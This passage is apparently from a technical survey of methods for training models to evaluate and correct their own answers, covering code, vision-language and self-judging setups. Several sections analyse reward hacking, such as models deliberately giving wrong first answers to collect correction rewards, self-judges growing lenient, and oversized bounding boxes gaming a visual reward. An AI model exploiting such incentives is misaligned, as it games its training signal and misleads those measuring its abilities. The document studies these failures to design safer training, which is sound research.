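Quality is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. In the second phase, the researchers replace the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's scores and fine-tune the model only on those score tokens, so this phase doesn't directly train the response. They repeat the cycle 15 times with 160 requests.

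The researchers call the squared term "calibration", although it measures agreement with a judge, not how often answers are right. On one test set, it rose from 0.632 to 0.731 for Qwen3-4B-Base. If the error were the same on every response, this would mean the error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A version of RLCR adapted to this task reached only 0.675 with about 5,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present before training. Given a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model ranked GPT-5.4's score among its five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The small number of training requests also fits this explanation. The gains persisted when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the responses instead of GPT-5.4.

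However, random guessing is a weak baseline. If a judge gave scores from 5 to 9 in 90% of cases, a model could reach 90% by always ranking those five digits highest, without evaluating the responses. The untrained model predicted middling scores better than very high or very low ones, as it would if it mostly guessed typical scores. After training, it predicted scores well across the whole range, so training may have taught it more than how to express what it already knew.

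Llama-3-8B-Base may also have learned a new ability, since it started lower than the Qwen model, at 0.501, but finished higher, at 0.749. To separate the explanations, a tester could measure how well each model ranks its own responses by quality before training. If a model already ranked them well but gave the wrong scores, that would mean training mostly taught it the judge's scale. If it ranked them poorly and improved with training, that would suggest a new ability.

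### Running code as evidence

When a model checks a program it has written, it can replace some of its own judgement with evidence from running the program. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a program, write tests for it, and run them with a Python interpreter. The model sees which tests failed and can revise both the program and the tests. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the interpreter is outside help. But the model must still work out what the program should produce, since a correct program can fail a wrong test.

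The model's tests earn a reward equal to the fraction of them that a known correct program passes. This reward alone would encourage tests that are correct but too easy to expose an error, so the tests also earn the same reward as the program that follows them. Each revised program earns five times the improvement in pass rate over the previous program, measured on the dataset's own tests. If the first program passes 40% of those tests and the second passes all of them, the second program and the model's tests before it each earn 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the improvement.

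Passing credit back led PAG's judge to call every answer wrong. ReVeal's per-turn reward doesn't create the same incentive, because a second program earns nothing for staying correct, so the model can't collect the same reward twice by making a needless revision. Rewards for tests also aren't passed back to the program before them, which keeps the model from writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

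During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 36.9% of the problems with its first program, 39.5% by the third turn and 42.4% by the nineteenth, although it had trained with at most three turns. Revision broke about 0.2% of the programs that were correct at first. A later version by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) reports improvement over more than 20 turns.

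In the one direct comparison, rewarding tests and revisions separately added little to final accuracy. A different 32B model, given up to six turns, reached 38.0% with the separate rewards and 37.5% with a reward for the final program alone. With ordinary training on single programs and no interpreter, accuracy was 33.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from running tests and revising, although the single-program approach also used much less computation.

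### The labels each method needs

All of these methods depend on information that the model will not have after training. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the need for human labelling by using reference solutions. The model first criticises an attempt with access to the reference solution, which makes the faults easier to find. It is then trained to produce similar criticism without seeing the solution.

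| Method | Labels during training | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| PAG, *FABSVer* and the method of Chen and colleagues | Answer key | Whether the final answer is right |
| RLCR | Answer key | The probability that the final answer is right |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and for criticisms of proofs, later automatic labels | The verifier's score and the faults behind it |
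| Self-Evaluation Elicitation | GPT-5.4's scores | Another model's opinion |
| ReVeal | Correct programs and tests | What a correct program should output |
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions | Its own criticism when it can see the solution |

Checking a model's verdicts against an answer key costs little, but it also rewards the model for approving a right answer that it reached through faulty reasoning. Experts can label the reasoning too, but their labels cost much more.

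Removing outside labels brings back the risk of a model becoming lenient with itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies training where one model writes responses and rewards them using its own answers to a checklist. Since both roles share the same parameters, an update can raise the reward by making the judge answer "yes" more often, without improving the responses. The researchers repeat each check and keep training the judge on examples with known labels. They add the model's own verdicts to that training only when the repeated checks largely agree. This doesn't completely remove the incentive to approve more responses, and repeated checks can make the same mistake.

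## Training self-evaluation in models that read images

A model that answers a question about an image can misread the image before it starts to reason. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in May and 20 in June, and the model, asked for the total, misreads the first bar as 60. It adds 60 and 20 and answers 80. To find the mistake, it has to look at the chart again, because the addition is correct and rereading only its own text won't reveal the error.

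A right answer doesn't prove that the model read the image correctly. In *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found right answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B whose reasoning described things that were not in the picture. They also measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Image tokens made up most of the input but received less than 20% of the attention in most layers. The attention result is only suggestive, because they measured only the first token of each answer, on 100 medical questions, and a model may need only a small part of an image.

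Wang and colleagues suspect that review often fails because of this kind of neglect, more than missing knowledge. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to review its answers, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.0% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photos. On AI2D, which uses school science diagrams, it fell from 83.9% to 71.9%. These results don't show that perception was to blame, because the review prompt began "There might be an error in the solution", which could also push a model to abandon right answers. A tester could separate the two causes by repeating the review with an accurate written description of each image.

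### Two ways a fixed reward can fail

Wang and colleagues first tried GRPO with a fixed reward for each outcome of a two-turn exchange. When correcting a wrong answer (0→1) earned more than keeping a right one (1→1), first-attempt accuracy collapsed because the model learned to give wrong answers first so that it could correct them. When keeping a right answer earned more, first attempts stayed accurate, but second attempts hardly improved on them.

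Suppose the reward is 2 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −1 for a wrong final answer. A model that knows the answer and keeps it gets 1. If it gives a wrong answer first and corrects it nine times out of ten, it gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average. Because GRPO credits the exchange as a whole, it reinforces the deliberate error along with the correction.

With the two rewards swapped, correcting a wrong answer still earns more than leaving it (1 instead of −1). But a model that copies its first answer already gets a reward of 2 whenever that answer is right, so it tends to copy, as in Kumar and colleagues' plain two-turn training.

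### AdaPO's changing rewards

Wang and colleagues' method, AdaPO (Adaptive Policy Optimization), sets the rewards separately for each question. The model answers the question several times, and $P$ is the share of these first answers that are wrong. The rewards then depend on whether $P$ is above or below a threshold $\theta$:

$$R_{0\to1} = 1 + K_{0\to1}(P-\theta), \qquad R_{1\to1} = 1 + K_{1\to1}(P-\theta)$$

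$$R_{1\to0} = -1 + K_{1\to0}\,P, \qquad R_{0\to0} = -1 + K_{0\to0}\,P$$

$K_{0\to1}$ and $K_{1\to0}$ are positive, and the other two constants are negative. The following table uses $K = \pm 1$ for right final answers, $K = \pm 0.5$ for wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Outcome | Hard question: 80% of first answers wrong | Easy question: 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0→1 (corrected) | 1.3 | 0.7 |
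| 1→1 (kept) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1→0 (spoiled) | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 0→0 (still wrong) | −1.4 | −1.1 |

On the hard question, the model gains 2.7 by correcting a wrong answer instead of leaving it, and 1.3 by keeping a right answer instead of changing it to a wrong one. On the easy question, it gains 1.8 by correcting and 2.2 by keeping. A single batch can therefore train the model to correct itself on one question and keep its answer on another, without separate stages.

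Wang and colleagues trained with a threshold of 0.6, chosen after trying several values. If half of the first answers are wrong, as in their illustration, the reward is 0.9 for correcting a wrong answer and 1.1 for keeping a right one. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow these formulas, because the appendix's list of settings gives $K_{0\to1}$ and $K_{1\to1}$ the opposite signs, which would make the reward for corrections highest on easy questions.

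The changing rewards don't remove the incentive for deliberate errors on hard questions. At the 80% error rate in the table, if the model corrects more than 78% of its wrong answers, a wrong first answer earns a higher average reward than a right one that the model keeps. Models rarely correct that many genuine errors, but deliberate ones are easy to correct. Deliberate errors would also raise $P$, which would raise the reward for corrections, so above the 78% threshold, making them could strengthen the incentive to make more.

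AdaPO counters this with two KL penalties, one on the first answer with weight $\beta_1$ and one on the second with weight $\beta_2$:

$$\beta_1 = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max(R_{0\to1} - R_{1\to1},\,0), \qquad \beta_2 = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max(R_{1\to1} - R_{0\to1},\,0)$$

When corrections earn more reward, $\beta_1$ rises and keeps first answers closer to those of the reference model. This discourages the model from making mistakes on purpose so that it can correct them. When kept answers earn more reward, $\beta_2$ rises to discourage the model from learning to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\beta_{\text{base}} = 0.001$, so $\beta_1$ is 0.007 and $\beta_2$ is 0.001 on the hard question in the table, and the two values swap on the easy question. Both are much smaller than the weight of 0.1 that SCoRe puts on first answers in its first stage,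 although the methods scale their rewards differently.

### AdaPO's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same mathematics and science questions with several methods. The table shows accuracy in percent on the first and second attempts.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | SCoRe | AdaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2 → 60.0 | 70.6 → 71.1 | 69.4 → 70.7 | 71.0 → 74.0 |
| MathVerse | 48.6 → 47.9 | 52.3 → 51.5 | 42.1 → 44.6 | 53.2 → 55.0 |
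| MathVision | 25.1 → 25.9 | 27.4 → 26.3 | 23.7 → 24.9 | 27.9 → 29.6 |
| WeMath | 62.1 → 57.8 | 68.8 → 65.7 | 60.4 → 68.0 | 69.1 → 73.4 |
| MMStar | 63.9 → 56.1 | 64.5 → 63.1 | 61.7 → 63.3 | 65.0 → 67.4 |
| AI2D | 83.9 → 71.9 | 80.5 → 80.9 | 80.6 → 79.5 | 81.6 → 85.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.9 → 32.4 | 37.6 → 35.4 | 36.7 → 37.8 | 38.8 → 40.2 |
| MMMU | 54.3 → 49.4 | 54.3 → 52.5 | 39.4 → 45.3 | 54.4 → 56.8 |
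| Average | 55.4 → 50.2 | 57.0 → 55.8 | 51.8 → 54.3 | 57.6 → 60.2 |

AdaPO had the highest accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons. In the other, the first attempt on AI2D, the untrained model did better. Models trained with two kinds of fine-tuning on recorded solutions, including STaR, still lost about 3.5 points of accuracy when they reviewed their answers.

Review adds almost the same average gain for AdaPO (2.6 points) as for SCoRe (2.5 points), so AdaPO's advantage comes almost entirely from better first answers. Training with SCoRe lowered first-answer accuracy on MMMU from 54.3% to 39.4%, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on MATH it raised first-answer accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained their version of SCoRe with a learning rate forty times AdaPO's, which may have damaged the model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

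The fairest comparison between AdaPO and GRPO is of AdaPO's second answers (60.2%) with GRPO's first answers (57.0%), since review makes the GRPO model worse. AdaPO leads by 3.2 points, but it must generate a second response to every question. Wang and colleagues did not test whether using that extra computation for review works better than taking a majority vote among several answers from the GRPO model. Their comparison with other published models is similarly uneven, because it sets AdaPO's second answers against the other models' first answers. On MathVista, AdaPO scores 74.0% to Vision-R1-7B's 73.5%, but AdaPO's first answers score only 71.0%.

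The experiment also measures only revision. The model never has to state whether its first answer is right, so part of the gain may come from solving the problem again. Of all the methods, AdaPO changed the smallest share of right answers to wrong ones, which suggests some ability to recognise right answers, but a model that usually repeated its first answer would also change few. The same leading prompt appeared in training and testing, so the model may have learned to discount that one hint. A test with neutral and differently worded prompts would show whether the skill is more general.

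To find out which parts of AdaPO mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| Same reward for kept and corrected answers | 55.1% | 53.8% | −1.3 |
| No reward-dependent KL penalties | 56.2% | 58.6% | +2.4 |
| No data filtering | 54.3% | 57.5% | +3.2 |

The changing rewards made the biggest difference. Wang and colleagues explain that without them the model tends to keep its first answer. But its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the second attempt, so it must also have changed some right answers to wrong ones. The KL penalties raised accuracy on both attempts by about 1.5 points and barely affected the gain from review.

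The data filter removes questions on which the model's answer is correct both before and after review in every sampled exchange (1→1), or wrong both times in every exchange (0→0). It also removes answers that were cut off. Training without the filter increased the gain from review to 3.2 points but lowered final accuracy by 2.7 points. The gain was larger because the first answers were weaker and left more errors to repair, so a developer who chose between the two models by their gain from review would pick the less accurate one.

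In two of the published examples, it is hard to tell from the outcome whether the model looked at the picture. In one, a trapezoid with parallel sides of 5 and 7 cm and slanted sides of 3 cm is split into a parallelogram and a triangle. The model first took one side of the triangle to be 5 cm instead of 3, got a perimeter of 10 cm, and chose "No correct answer". On review it used the right length and got 8 cm. It may have looked at the figure again, but 10 was not among the numerical options, which already suggested an error.

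The other example asks for the angle at the corner of a square, where a circle is centred on that corner. The model correctly answered 90°, but its reasoning was that the square's diagonals are diameters of the circle. This is impossible because the circle's centre is at one end of a diagonal. When the model reviewed its answer, it repeated the claim and kept the answer. AdaPO gives this exchange the full reward for a kept answer because its reward depends only on the final answers.

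### Drawing the model's guess on the image

Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, give the model a new image to look at when it reviews its answer. In one task, the model has to point to an item in a table, such as the cell that contains a certain number. A program draws a red dot where the model pointed and returns an enlarged view of that area. The model can then move the dot or declare its answer final. The dot doesn't show the right location, but it lets the model check whether the dot is on the number instead of having to judge the coordinates themselves.

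Making the error visible did little to help untrained models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B found 5.3% of the targets with a single guess and 5.6% with review, and it repeated its previous guess in 77.3% of its exchanges. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.9% to 19.8% and repeated its previous guess in 58.0% of its exchanges. VL-Rethinker-7B, a model trained to reflect at length in text, found only 15.1% of the targets.

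Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on examples in which a wrong guess is followed by corrections, leaving the wrong guess itself out of the training signal. They then used reinforcement learning with three additions, which together they call VRRL:

- *Random turn masking.* Training picks a random turn in each exchange and updates the model only on that turn and the ones after it. In an exchange of four turns, it reinforces the last turn every time but the first turn in only a quarter of cases, so a correction lends much less credit to the mistake before it.
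- *Buffered roll-in.* When an exchange ends in a wrong answer, the system stores everything up to the point where the model stopped. The model later resumes from there and earns a reward for fixing the error. This keeps up the supply of errors to practise on as the model improves.
- *A reward for progress.* A right final answer earns 1. A wrong one can still earn partial credit if the guesses moved closer to the target.

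A right final answer earns the same whether or not the first guess was right, so deliberate errors bring no extra reward.

The clearest results come from a second task, in which the model plans the shortest safe path through a maze and a program draws the path on the map. The models trained on small mazes and were then tested on larger ones, 6 or 7 squares to a side.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: accuracy | Gain from review | Qwen3-VL-4B: accuracy | Gain from review |
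|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 25.9% | +2.8 | 40.8% | +11.0 |
| The same, then plain GRPO | 26.0% | 0 | 36.0% | 0 |
| The same, then VRRL | 39.2% | +13.6 | 52.2% | +23.0 |

Plain GRPO again led to behaviour collapse, in which the models gave one path and stopped. Subtracting the gain due to review from VRRL's accuracy leaves about 26% and 29% for its first paths, no better than the GRPO models, so its advantage on larger mazes came from the review.

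In the pointing task, review seems to explain less of the improvement. On unfamiliar tables and charts, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% with VRRL and 40.0% with plain GRPO. A version with only the stored mistakes never learned to review but still scored 42.6%, because it had learned to point better the first time.

This isn't quite intrinsic self-correction, because a program draws the guess. The program has no information about the right answer, but it helps relate the coordinates to the image. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that for many questions about photographs, there is nothing comparable to draw. A model can mark a location or a path, but there is no obvious way to mark the answer to "Why is the woman laughing?"

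### Self-judging without an answer key

AdaPO and VRRL both need known answers for training. *When Models Judge Themselves* addresses the case where there are images and questions but no answers. It belongs to a different branch of the field, self-improvement, in which a model's own output becomes the data that updates the model. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish this from self-refinement, in which a model updates a response. In self-improvement, the model uses its judgement during training, and users may get just one answer that the model hasn't reviewed.

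In this method, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, start from the agreement among a model's answers. Each answer's initial reward $r$ is the share of samples that reached the same result. A frozen copy of the original model then reads each solution and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. The score becomes a multiplier:

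$$R = r \cdot \big(1 + a\,H(s) - b\,L(s)\big)$$

Here $H$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score passes an upper threshold, and $L$ does the same as the score drops below a lower one. A high score can therefore raise the reward by at most the fraction $a$, and a low score can cut it by at most $b$. A badly formatted answer also loses 0.5.

Suppose three of five answers to a counting question give the same wrong number and the other two are right. Majority voting gives each wrong answer a reward of 1 and each right answer 0. Under Wu and colleagues' method, the initial rewards are 0.6 for the wrong answers and 0.4 for the right ones. If the judge's multiplier is 0.75 for the wrong solutions and 1.25 for the right ones, the rewards become 0.45 and 0.50, and training favours the right answer. If four of the five gave that wrong number, the same multipliers would produce rewards of 0.60 and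 0.25, and training would still favour the wrong one.

The limits on the multiplier protect training from a bad judge, but they also limit how much a good judge can influence it. If the multiplier can range only from 0.5 to 1.5, the judge can overturn a majority of at most three to one.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of questions and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, it was 34.6%.

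| Training questions | Majority vote as label | Agreement and self-judging | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR1 | 36.1% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| GeoQA | 36.0% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Geometry3K | 35.4% | 37.9% | 37.7% |

Training without answers came close to training with them. The model's judgement contributed to the gain in an ablation on two of the benchmarks, where the average rose from 22.65% to 22.85% with the agreement reward alone, to 24.20% with the judge's score alone, and to 26.90% with both. Also basing each update on the relative sizes of the rewards, so that several reasonable answers keep some probability, raised the average to 27.55%.

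On MathVision, majority voting lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 12.8% to 9.6%, while self-judging raised it to 16.3%. For the newer and much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, self-judging raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 53.5%. These results don't show that the models got better at self-evaluation, because the judge stays frozen throughout and the benchmarks measure only the accuracy of answers.

### When agreement bypasses the image

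Rewarding agreement among a model's answers carries a particular risk with images, because the answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the picture. For example, a model asked what a skateboard is resting on may answer "a ramp" in every sample because skateboards are often on ramps, and so earn the full reward without using the image.

Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, where a model trained on agreement described a skateboard on a metal ledge as being on a ramp. They call the fault *visual under-conditioning*. Their evidence is that two models trained on agreement, EvoLMM and iReasoner, got better at reasoning but worse at describing images. EvoLMM, when trained from Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 0.70 points lower than that model on COCO captions by CIDEr, a measure that compares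 captions with human-written ones.

Heakl, Choi and colleagues later found similarly mixed results in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). At 2 billion parameters, EvoLMM raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0% on ScienceQA but lowered it from 40.8% to 38.0% on OK-VQA, whose questions require both a photo and general knowledge. EvoLMM lowered OK-VQA accuracy by only 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters and raised it slightly at 8 billion.

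This evidence is indirect. A loss of 0.70 CIDEr points is small against a starting score of 21.54, and OK-VQA also depends on knowledge that isn't in the image. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the earlier methods trained on mathematical and scientific images, so the models may have become worse at everyday photos because this training didn't include them. A direct test would remove or blur the images and count how many answers stay the same, before and after training on agreement. A higher count after training would mean the model was relying less on the images.

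Venkatraman and colleagues' own method, VISE, replaces agreement with two checks that depend on the image. The model picks an object in an unlabelled picture and draws a box around it. Then:

1. A program flips, crops or slightly rotates the picture, and the model draws the box again. The reward is higher the better the new box matches the old one after the same transformation.
2. A program blurs the contents of the original box. The model earns 1 if it judged the object visible before the blurring and not visible afterwards, and 0 otherwise.

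Each check supplies half of the reward. A model that answers "visible" by default fails the second check, but neither check requires a tight box. A box covering the whole image still matches perfectly after the image is flipped, and blurring the whole image may well hide the object too. The KL penalty discourages such a large change in behaviour but doesn't remove the incentive to draw oversized boxes.

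After this training, Qwen3-VL-2B put somewhat more attention on image tokens in its middle and later layers, and its CIDEr score on COCO rose from 21.54 to 38.39. Some of that increase could come from captions closer in style to the human ones, though the model also mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image. However, in Heakl and colleagues' comparison, VISE lowered scores at all three model sizes on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered without the image.

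Attention can also serve as a training signal. From the solutions a model writes, *Learn to Think* keeps only those that reach the known right answer, then removes those written with relatively little attention to the image. For each question, Zhong and colleagues calculate how far each solution's attention to the image is from the average, and drop solutions more than 0.5 standard deviations below it. If the model puts 10%, 14%, 15% and 17% of its attention on the image in four solutions, the first is dropped because it is 1.6 standard deviations below the average. Because the filter compares solutions only with one another, it can't detect when attention to the image is too low in all of them.

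Their full method, which also completes the promising beginnings of failed solutions, raised the average performance of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by up to 13.66%. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) directly rewards attention to the relevant region of an image, measured relative to attention to the whole image at the tokens where the model is least certain. This requires someone to mark the relevant region in the training images. A model can also receive the reward for attending to the right bar of a chart and still misread the bar's height.

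### Checking one visual fact at a time

Heakl and colleagues' method, VQS, divides the judgement into parts small enough for the model to handle. The model first turns an image into a structured record, such as a list of the objects in a photo or the values in a chart. Fixed programs write questions from the record and compute the answers. The same model then looks at the image again and checks, one by one, each fact that a program used, rather than judging whether the answer is right.

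In one illustration, a photo shows one mug, but three of five sampled answers are "two". Majority voting would make "two" the label. VQS counts the mugs in the record, gets one, and prompts the model to confirm the entry. It also drops questions that the model can answer without the image and those the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

People checked the labels that three methods gave to the same 500 questions. From the published percentages, the counts are approximately:

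| Source of the label | Questions kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among five answers | 460 | 351 | 109 |
| Model as judge of whole answers | 454 | 373 | 81 |
| VQS | 380 | 359 | 21 |

VQS kept about as many correct labels as the other methods and far fewer wrong ones. Label errors can also accumulate during training. With VisPlay, another method based on majority votes, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

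Cleaner labels led to better models. VQS raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average on ten benchmarks from 59.2% to 62.4%, a gain of 3.2 points, while VISE, the best earlier method, raised it by 1.0 point. VQS gained 2.3 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Two further rounds of training brought the 2B model's gain to 3.8 points. Without the step that confirms each fact, the 2B model's average was 1.5 points lower. The models answer in a single attempt, so the benchmarks don't show whether they also became better at judging their answers.

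The same checks help train the part of the system that writes the records. The model writes four records of an image, and training uses the one with the largest share of confirmed facts if it is clearly better than the average of the four. According to human raters, this raised the share of correct facts in the records from 80.8% to 87.6%. With a single yes-or-no verdict on each whole record, the share reached only 85.0%. A single verdict doesn't show whether a record has one error or five, and a short claim is easier to check. About 13% of the answers to questions from the unimproved records were wrong, and training on those questions lowered the model's average to 58.0%, which was worse than no training.

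VQS needs no labelled answers, but people wrote its 70 families of question templates, and the templates cover only information that a record can contain. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other systems in their survey of self-improvement. Newer systems mostly tie a model's criticism to an outside signal, such as a program or a search, and few still rely on self-correction alone.

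The same model writes and checks the records, so it may miss or misread the same things both times. Heakl and colleagues altered a number or a label in 247 facts, and the checker rejected 244 of them. Planted errors can be easier to notice than a model's own, so they also had four other models check the facts that the original checker had accepted. The share of facts that at least two of the four rejected was zero for claims that an object was present, 8.3% for values read from charts, and 26.7% for arrows in diagrams. The other models may be wrong in some of these cases, but the pattern suggests that a model can check its own claims about whether an object is present much more reliably than those about which way an arrow points.
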